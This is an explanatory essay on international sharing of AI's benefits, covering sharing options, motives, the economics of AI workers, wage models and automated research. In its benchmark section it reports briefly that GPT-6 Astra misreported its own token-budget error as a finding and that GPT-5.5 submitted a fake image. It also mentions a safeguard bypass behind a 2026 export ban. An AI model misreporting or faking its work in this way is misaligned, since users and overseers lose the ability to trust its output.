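# Future AI capabilities and the sharing of AI's benefits between countries

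## What is AI benefit sharing, and why does it depend on what AI can do?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines international AI benefit sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The efforts are for countries that would otherwise get these benefits late or not at all. Economic benefits may include higher output, company profits and tax revenue, and social benefits may include better medical care and schooling.

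The definition covers only "efforts" to spread AI's benefits, so a company that sells chatbot subscriptions abroad at its usual price isn't sharing those benefits, even though its sales spread them. It would be sharing them if it cut the price in Ethiopia so that more Ethiopians could subscribe, even if it expected to profit. Dennis and colleagues count regional pricing among the options for benefit sharing, and note that Netflix and Microsoft already price by region for commercial reasons.

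Calls to share AI's benefits come from people who disagree on much else. The UN's advisory body on AI wants sharing to support sustainable development. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. Trump administration officials have argued for bringing American AI to emerging markets to counter rivals' influence there.

What a sharing scheme has to deliver depends on what AI can do at the time. A scheme to share chatbots needs internet connections, cheap accounts and models that handle local languages. If AI systems come to do whole jobs, the computing power to run millions of them becomes the scarce resource. If AI finds a cure for malaria, recipients need pills and clinics to hand them out, but they don't need AI itself.

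Most sharing would have to start from frontier states, the countries that host developers of the most capable AI models. Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that these were mainly the United States and China, and that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the frontier. The United States and China also account for around 65% of the world's AI investment, according to the World Economic Forum (2026).

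### What countries can share, and why they would

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production: the inputs to AI, the finished systems, and the money that the systems earn.

The inputs are computing power ("compute"), skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers of AI services, as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. Each input is of little use without the others. A data centre does little for a country whose engineers have left, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run it afterwards. The more a country uses AI, the more inference compute it needs.

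The second option is to share access to finished systems. Users can reach a model through an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. The developer can cut off either kind of access. But anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware, and nobody can withdraw the downloaded copy. Governments can help with the cost of access, though the sums so far have sometimes been tiny. For example, between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender, authorised just under $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology.

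The third option is to share money. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. One advantage of money over the other two options is that the recipient can spend it on AI or on something else.

Which option a giver prefers depends a good deal on its motive. Some givers want faster growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues cite a UN projection that 590 million still will in 2030. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI programmes for development in Africa. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that such help is more than charity, because everyone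 has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this claim partly on the view that inventions grow out of knowledge that humanity built up together.

Others care more about control than income. They want technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside influence. A subsidised subscription to a foreign chatbot does not give a country that ability. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) sets out a plan that would, in which mid-sized economies pool their computing centres and researchers to train competitive frontier models of their own. It estimates that Europe and its partners would probably have enough compute for a frontier model within a few years, although keeping up after that would take far more investment. The poorest countries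 have little to contribute to such a pool.

The third motive is geopolitical. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese diplomat Wang Yi invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation, while China offered models at little or no cost. The same week, the G7 discussed access to leading American models for "trusted partners". States can also have geopolitical motives other than gaining influence. A frontier state might offer access on condition that the recipient adopts safety rules, or share a protective tool because doing so protects the frontier state too. The United States, for example, gives satellite-tracking data to other countries, including China, to prevent collisions in orbit.

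These motives can clash within a single deal. A giver who seeks influence may welcome the dependence that a recipient seeking self-determination will fear. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suspect that "sharing" may really mean dependency. Their evidence comes from older schemes. In global health, poorer countries provide genetic resources for research but usually don't get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products.

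*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing differently, as a fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety", and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. Under this definition, releasing a dangerous model would arguably not be benefit sharing. Dennis and colleagues do count it as benefit sharing and treat the danger as a drawback to weigh. Their definition is more useful for comparing capabilities, since some capabilities differ mainly in how dangerous they are.

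### Benefit sharing and power sharing

A frontier state that shares for strategic reasons has to decide how much of its lead to give away. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which markedly strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. Monetary aid, new cures and monitored access to advanced models count as benefit sharing. Handing over a frontier model's weights or offensive military technology, or granting the recipient a veto over the giver's key AI decisions, counts as power sharing.

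Justen argues that a state might share power because sharing benefits alone may not be enough to secure another state's cooperation. If the United States offered China aid in return for not developing extremely advanced AI, China would have to consider that the United States might later break the deal, keep sole control of a powerful technology and leave China with nothing. A real share in the technology would give China a better guarantee, but it would be a much larger concession by the United States.

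The distinction is fuzzy, as Justen says. Even money starts to look like power if the sum is very large and the giver can never take it back. A giver sharing AI systems can adjust the terms by offering a narrow model for, say, healthcare instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind the best. It can also monitor access, keep the right to revoke it, or limit the speed and the number of copies. Most of these restrictions also reduce the benefit to the recipient. A hospital system, for example, would have trouble relying on a slow, old model that might be withdrawn next month.

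As models grow stronger, an ordinary product can also become a source of power, even if the company sells it in the same way. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models of the American company Anthropic, which complied by shutting both off for every customer. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable's users from using the hacking abilities of Mythos, its underlying model. Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor ones that other public models could also find. Anthropic kept selling its weaker models throughout.

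Eighteen days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and the department kept the right to reimpose the ban. Some European lawmakers called this ability to shut off access a "kill switch". A commercial subscription sold to consumers had temporarily become a controlled export because the model was skilled at hacking.

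AI models can also become easier to share over time. Relative power depends on the gap between two countries, so once the leader has built a better model, it can share last year's best one without losing its lead. The danger to everyone else is less sure to fall, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen keeps that ability however far ahead the leader gets, although defences may improve.

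### Rival goods, complements and four tests

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and non-rival if it does not. An hour on an AI chip is rival, while a mathematical proof or a drug formula is non-rival. An AI model is partly both. Its weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, but each running copy uses chips and electricity, so even when a model is free, someone has to pay to run it.

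A non-rival good does not always reach the people who need it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 Jan Palfijn, who had independently invented a similar device, published the details, and within a decade forceps became part of standard practice. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design without royalties, and the belt spread quickly around the world. In both cases, copying took nothing from the inventor except an advantage over competitors, but that advantage was enough reason for the Chamberlens to keep their design secret for a century.

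A complement is something that a capability needs before it yields a benefit. Internet access is one example. Two billion people lack it, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of the population was online in 2023, with a wide gap between urban and rural areas. Support for local languages is another. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) thought that AI without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians. The UN's scientific panel on AI lists data, appropriate compute, skills, workflows and institutions, as reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel judged that data is the most reusable of these and currently attracts the least investment.

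Four questions then bring out how a new capability changes the job of a sharing scheme.

- **How much is it worth to the recipient?** The answer depends on the complements at hand as much as on the capability. An excellent diagnostic system is worth little to a district with no drugs to prescribe.
- **Does it spread by itself?** If so, a scheme has less to add. ChatGPT was already available in all but seven UN member states in January 2025 (parts of Ukraine aside), though stronger systems may not travel as easily.
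- **Can its owner withhold it?** An owner who can has something to bargain with, and also a means of coercion. An owner who cannot has nothing to offer, since the recipient will get the thing anyway.
- **Is it dangerous to hand over?** This covers harm to third parties as well as loss of the giver's lead.

The table applies these questions to five cases, including AI workers and automated researchers. An AI worker is an AI system that carries out whole tasks or jobs that a person would otherwise do for pay. An automated researcher chooses, runs and interprets research with little or no human direction. For AI workers, much depends on who owns the chips. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a "Compute South" of countries that must rent advanced chips from the countries that have them, and predicts that the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents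 will differ from place to place.

| | Worth to the recipient | Spreads by itself? | Can the owner withhold it? | Dangerous to hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | Modest: helps with text, advice and code, for people who are online | Mostly: companies want users everywhere | Partly: accounts can close, but downloaded weights stay | Usually low: rises with skills such as hacking |
| **AI worker** | Potentially large: does whole jobs, but each extra one needs chips and power | Partly: companies will sell it to whoever can pay for the compute | Yes if rented; no once open weights run on local chips | Moderate: can also work for fraudsters and hackers |
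| **Automated researcher** | Very large in time: less at first where laboratories are few | Slowly: findings travel, but the developer gains by keeping the system | Yes: the developer need not release it at all | High: might design weapons or build stronger AI |
| **Cure** | Large: saves lives directly, if clinics can deliver it | Only in part: the formula travels, factories and nurses do not | For a time: through patents or secrecy, until others copy or rediscover it | Low: treats patients without adding much to a state's power |
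| **Cash payment** | Equal to the sum: the recipient chooses what to buy | No: somebody has to decide to pay | Yes, up to the moment of payment | Low: unless the sum is large enough to shift power |

The entries are rough judgements, especially those for the AI worker and the automated researcher, which depend on how good and how cheap such systems become. But value and danger rise together from the chatbot to the automated researcher, so a frontier state has most reason to keep the systems that recipients would most want. Cures and cash, by contrast, are worth a lot and pose little threat, but they will reach recipients only if somebody pays for them and delivers them. This suggests that a frontier state could avoid the danger of sharing an automated researcher by keeping the system at home and giving away its discoveries.

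### Present needs and slow institutions

All this can look like a distraction in a country where clinics lack steady electricity, since officials who negotiate over the profits of future AI have less time to work on the power grid. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, so governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies. They can afford to adopt AI by improving governance and giving businesses the conditions to use it productively. The UN panel similarly advises starting from the problem and the resources available, and considering a narrow system or an adapted open-weight model before anything more ambitious.

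One argument for planning benefit sharing early is that a power line, a drug regulator or an international fund takes years to set up, and a new AI capability may arrive sooner. Current aid provides little to build on, since *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes most projects as phased assistance without continuous institutional support. In April 2025, Wiaterek and Snoeij asked what redistribution mechanisms could be in place within 6 to 18 months, before the most disruptive effects of AI arrived, and that period has now passed.

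Planning early does not guarantee that countries will share AI's benefits, though. The UN's target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income, is decades old, yet only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because electricity, connectivity, good records and trained staff are needed now and would also make nearly everything in the table more useful. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors interested in development fund digital infrastructure now, as a promising and low-risk option, regardless of how frontier AI develops. The two sides disagree more about purchases that make sense only if one view of the future is right. A government that buys many AI chips today has less money to spend on the electricity grid, and the chips may be out of date by the time AI workers are good enough to run on them. By contrast, an agreement on who gets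 future cures, and at what price, mainly requires negotiators' time.

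## What would a country gain from AI workers that draw no wage?

An AI worker draws no wage, but every hour of its work takes inference compute (chips and electricity). The customer pays for that compute, plus a margin to the company that owns the model. Suppose an accounting firm in Zambia replaces a bookkeeper with a rented AI system. The bookkeeper spent most of her wage in Zambia, while the rent goes to a model developer and a data-centre owner who are probably both abroad. Whether Zambia gains depends on how high the rent is, what the AI system can do for that price, and what the bookkeeper does next.

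### The price of a day's work

OpenAI's internal use of AI gives a sense of what a lot of very capable AI labour costs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software largely on their own. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the list prices an outside customer would pay, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's own cost was presumably lower, since it doesn't pay itself a margin.

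In its 2025 classification, the World Bank counted a country as low-income if its average income per person was $1,135 a year or less. One OpenAI researcher uses AI worth more in a day than an average person in such a country earns in two years.

Each researcher runs several agents at once, though. On average, their agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which puts the price of one agent's workday at around $420. This figure is rough, because it divides the median bill by the average running time. It is probably too low, since a few heavy users raise the average but not the median. The top researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

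The table shows the annual bill if the price falls 10-fold or 100-fold, assuming 250 working days a year, and compares each bill with an income of $1,135.

| Price of AI | AI for one OpenAI researcher, per year | Equals the yearly income of | One agent working full time, per year | Equals the yearly income of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | $600,000 | 530 people | $105,000 | 93 people |
| 10 times cheaper | $60,000 | 53 people | $10,500 | 9 people |
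| 100 times cheaper | $6,000 | 5 people | $1,050 | Just under 1 person |

If the price fell 10-fold, a full-time agent would still cost more than most employers in a low-income country could pay. If it fell 100-fold, the agent would cost slightly less than the average income there. That average includes children and others who don't earn, so the agent would be cheaper than many local employees and far cheaper than a local engineer.

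AI research is an expensive use of AI, but so is difficult work in other fields. Answering routine letters would need much less compute. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, which is less than its predecessor cost (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). It still averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on one set of benchmarks (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). The $26.54 is more than eight days' income at the World Bank's threshold. Many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2 (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). There must be more such tasks where human labour is cheap.

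A lower price for AI may not mean a lower bill, because people buy more of something useful when it gets cheaper or better. OpenAI put the median researcher's use at just over $600 a day in mid-August, and that figure had roughly quadrupled by October. Emberson finds the same trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

As part of a sharing scheme, a frontier state could persuade its companies to give up their profit margin on sales to poor countries. The companies would lose little if those customers would not have paid full price anyway. The price would still have to cover chips and electricity.

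### What happens to wages

If an AI system can do a day's work for $42, no employer needs to pay a person more than that for the same work. The ceiling on the wage is therefore the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute the job needs. This ceiling has no effect while it is above what people already earn, so the same AI system might replace a clerk in Toronto years before it replaces a lower-paid clerk in Lilongwe.

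In a 2025 paper, *We Won't Be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute, and that the stock of compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while hospitality might be supplementary. In his model, AI does all the bottleneck work in the long run, though people may keep some of the supplementary work.

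In a simplified version of his result, output = A × (Q + H). Here Q is the compute at work in the economy, H is the compute needed to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Q can grow for a very long time, but H is limited by the number of people. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), so it shrinks towards zero as Q grows. If computers do 99 times as much work as people, workers receive 1% of all income.

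In this model, workers still earn a wage equal to the value of the compute needed to replace them. But wages stop rising with the economy, and nearly all further growth goes to the owners of compute. If everyone stopped working, output would hardly change.

Restrepo describes the end of the process. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study the transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper about artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can perform every task that humans can. They treat work as a set of tasks that are automated in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Automation pushes wages down because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, but it also pushes wages up because investment adds machines and buildings that make the remaining human work more valuable.

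If there are always more complex tasks that only people can do, and automation reaches them slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of human tasks, automation eventually reaches it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh simulate a business-as-usual scenario and two AGI scenarios, in which AI can do everything within 20 years or within five. Output grows much faster in both AGI scenarios than under business as usual, but workers end up losing.

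Neither paper is a forecast, and both leave out borders, which are important for benefit sharing. A government can tax the owners of compute to support everyone else in its own country, but a Zambian bookkeeper has no vote in the country where those owners pay tax.

### Who gains in a country that owns no AI

Suppose the bookkeeper earned $300 a month and the AI system costs $100 a month. The firm is $200 better off and she is $300 worse off, so Zambians as a group are $100 poorer, which is the rent that now goes abroad. The country gains only if she finds other work that produces more than $100 a month. If Zambians owned the model and the chips, the owner's margin would stay in the country even if she never worked again.

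A country gains more when AI does work that nobody was doing before. Say an AI system plans deliveries for a wholesaler and saves $100 a day in fuel and spoiled food. If renting the system from abroad costs $40 a day, the country gains $60. If only one company sells such a system, it might charge $95, and nearly all of the gain would leave the country. Competition between sellers would push the price down towards the cost of compute. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the economist Daniel Björkegren therefore recommends having several suppliers of both models and data centres. This would also reduce the risk that one supplier or government cuts the country off.

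Who gets the $60 depends on the local market. Shoppers pay less for food if wholesalers compete, but if one family controls the trade, that family keeps the money.

Some people in a country without AI would also own things that the AI economy needs, such as land, ports or minerals. Korinek and Suh find that such scarce resources can make wages fall further, because they hold back growth and their owners take more of the income. A country with these resources could still do well as a whole, but past experience is discouraging. Rethink Priorities notes in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) that the Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply and remains among the poorest countries. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, unregulated rare earth mining boomed to meet Chinese demand, and the revenue helped finance the military regime.

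Rethink Priorities also worries that AI workers could weaken citizens' bargaining power with their government. Rulers have often improved schools, roads and laws because they needed a productive workforce, and a government that lives on mineral revenue and rents AI workers needs its citizens less. This might take decades to matter, but it could do more harm than the rent it pays.

The AI workers themselves might also have a claim on the income. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems may realistically become conscious or strongly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start preparing for this. If such a system can suffer or has interests, making it work without pay or the freedom to stop could seriously wrong it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people should avoid the problem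 by building only machines to which they owe nothing. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, mainly because this would give them a reason to cooperate with people. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, so it would be premature to budget for AI wages. But if AI workers were owed something, the cheap labour that countries hope to share would cost more, and someone would have to decide whether the developer, the customer or the recipient country pays.

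### How much of a job AI can do now

All of this assumes AI systems that can do whole jobs. The best current systems can do parts of many jobs, and that limitation matters a lot to a customer with no expert staff to do the rest.

The research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded them by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

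Epoch had run an earlier round in October with six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The score is the share of items on a marking sheet that the work satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, since a manager would reject or revise the work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A customer who hired the AI because no expert was available probably couldn't catch that mistake, though a reader who knew the subject could.

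Progress can still be abrupt. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An employer saves a limited amount with a system that reaches 82% and needs checking, and much more once it no longer needs checking.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, based on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In the latest published round, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%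 because the American export ban in June had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic has since released two stronger versions of the model, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do today.

The index also helps show when AI labour is worth buying. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, as The Decoder reports, or $600 each on average. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, but a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed also pays for the failures. At a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result could cost up to about $950, more than hiring the freelancer. At 50% it would cost at most $300. Somebody also has to sort the good work from the bad, and AI can't yet do this reliably. 新智元 reports that automated judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold, and that in one 3D modelling project GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image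 of a model, which a judge could detect only by opening the file.

A newer benchmark, ORGWorld, tests whether agents can complete a simulated nine-hour workday while following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If that pattern holds in real offices, a country that can afford only weaker models might get AI workers that can't do the job at all, rather than ones that do it slightly worse.

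These tests cover work that people do on computers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

Robots already weld, paint and move goods well in factories and warehouses, where the surroundings are predictable, and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. General-purpose robots are less mature. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them, but they still made mistakes at jobs that most people find easy. Repairing a water pump or weeding a sloping field of mixed crops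 is harder, because each case is a little different and the robot needs both dexterity and judgement.

Even very capable robots would spread differently from software, because a developer can copy a model almost for free, while a factory must build each robot and the buyer must ship it, charge it and find spare parts. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree advertised a small humanoid for $5,900, which is about five years' income at the World Bank's threshold, and it was designed for developers rather than for farm work. More than half of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture. For most of them, the AI workers of the near future would give advice and make plans, and people would still do the manual work.

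### Too few experts, or fewer jobs to lose

Björkegren argues that AI, given what it can do now, should help most where there are already skilled people to direct it. Less than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, as managers, technicians or professionals, compared with 41% in high-income countries. Companies in rich countries ask these employees to add AI to what they already do, starting with emails and slides and moving on to harder tasks. He calls this grafting, and a country with few knowledge workers has little to graft AI onto.

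OpenAI is an extreme example of grafting. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The agents were worth that much to people who could choose good problems and recognise bad answers. Even so, some researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

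AI workers also need other things that are scarce, such as digital records. A country can rent a data centre abroad, but an AI system can't manage stock for a shop that keeps no records, or follow up patients whose clinic writes everything on paper. Björkegren adds that more intelligence would do little to solve some problems. If millions of data scientists worked on helping small farms, the returns would probably be low, because other things hold those farms back.

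He counters that full automation could reverse the advantage. If AI can do a whole knowledge job, a country no longer needs a knowledge worker to guide it. A shopkeeper with little schooling could ask for a complete marketing strategy instead of help with a spreadsheet. Small manufacturers could get designs that would otherwise need a team of industrial engineers. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so an AI system that could safely give medical advice on its own would fill a much larger gap in Kenya.

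Full automation would push down the pay of knowledge workers everywhere, but in a poor country they are a small part of the workforce, and many more people would benefit from cheaper services. Björkegren also expects less resistance to AI there. In New York state, by contrast, a proposed law would restrict chatbots from giving advice that normally comes from licensed professionals. Countries with fewer such professions and rules may let AI do more, but their patients may also have no one to turn to when it makes a mistake.

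I find the counterpoint plausible only for AI that is much more reliable than today's.

 

The AI systems in Epoch's results still need an expert to check their work. Björkegren expects that even automated services will need oversight from experienced entrepreneurs and scientists. Brazil and India may have enough of these people, but poorer countries may not. The poorest countries may therefore have to wait longest for the AI workers that would help them most, those that can work without expert oversight, while rich countries benefit from the kind that exists now.

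### Service jobs sold abroad

Middle-income countries that sell office work to richer ones have more to lose. Call centres are the clearest case, because customers abroad can switch from a person to a chatbot without moving anything.

As Björkegren notes, some knowledge workers in low- and middle-income countries already work on rich countries' problems, in call centres and outsourced business services. Outsourced office work employs well over a million people in the Philippines alone. These workers' wages come from abroad, so if chatbots replaced them, their countries would lose export income as well as jobs.

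The losses may not come all at once. A company saves less by replacing a call centre worker in Manila with a chatbot than by replacing one in Chicago, so the expensive jobs are likely to go first. Some companies may even move work to Manila, but they would stop once chatbots became cheaper than Filipino staff for most calls.

Freelance work, which clients can also buy from anywhere, has changed moderately so far. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Education, ratings and job history became worse predictors of who got hired, while hourly rate became a better one, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. This might help people in low-wage countries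 win contracts for a while, but they would be competing on price with software that keeps getting cheaper. Some demand is growing, too. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours, though these go to freelancers who can use AI well.

The larger danger is to countries that have not yet built such industries. Exporting goods made with cheap labour has been the most reliable way out of poverty, but Rethink Priorities warns that automation in rich countries could erode that wage advantage, and that AI also threatens services, the main alternative. A factory owner who can run robots in Ohio has less reason to open a plant in Ethiopia. Robots are not yet good or cheap enough to replace low-wage workers across most of manufacturing, so poor countries can still grow through exports. But if automation ends that, cheap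 AI advice would not replace the wages that factories and call centres would have paid, and a recipient country would need a share of the income from AI as well as access to it.

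## What changes when AI does the research itself?

An AI worker that balances a firm's books benefits that one firm, but if an AI system finds a way to keep a vaccine stable without a fridge, every clinic in the world could use the method, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A country can therefore gain from automated research without owning any models or chips, provided that somebody publishes the result and the country has the means to use it.

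Companies don't always publish what their AI discovers, though. Anthropic put its most famous mathematical result online for anyone to check, while Google used one of its AI discoveries privately for over a year. When Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in the internet's encryption, they told the US government and kept the details from almost everyone else.

### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs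 had checked it.

Mathematicians everywhere benefited at once. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides the scripts for one check so that others can repeat it. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which took five hours to check thoroughly in one case. Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

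The economic gain so far is small. The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis, which guarantees that one fast test for prime numbers is always correct. But software has long used similar tests with a negligible chance of error.

A sharing scheme could have added little to the proof, which was already free, but it could have helped with the next one. A mathematician in Dakar can download the proof, but may not be able to afford weeks of Claude's time to work on a question of her own.

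### A discovery that Google used alone

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best on automatic tests. AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google had already been using the rule for over a year, and it frees up an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%.

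Google got nearly all of this gain. DeepMind's paper includes the scheduling rule, which is a few lines long, but the rule fits Google's own machines and workloads. Earlier publication would mainly have helped other owners of huge data centres. A country like Malawi would have gained more from a share of the savings, or from a few runs of AlphaEvolve on a problem such as scheduling its power stations. Google kept AlphaEvolve to itself at first, and later began to offer it to selected cloud customers.

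A company can also patent a discovery, which is often better for other countries than secrecy. The patent has to explain how the invention works, normally expires after 20 years, and applies only where the company has obtained it. If a company patented a new battery in America, Europe and China but not in Malawi, a Malawian factory could legally make the battery and sell it at home. The factory would still need the skills and equipment, and it couldn't export the battery to places where it is patented.

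Automated research may push companies towards secrecy. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that only a person can be named as an inventor on a patent. A company whose AI did all the inventive work might not get a patent, so it would have more reason to keep the invention secret.

### Flaws in the internet's encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

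The companies had already told the US government about the discovery. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare also got a briefing, its chief executive said. Most other countries apparently had to wait for public statements on 2 December, which said only that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in use. American guidance issued the same day told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Outside experts have been trying to guess from this guidance which algorithms are weak.

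The secrecy may do most people little harm. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people who use well-run online services will get the upgrade automatically. A finance ministry that runs its own ageing tax system won't, and its engineers have to decide what to replace first without knowing what is weak. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organisations will rush the upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down.

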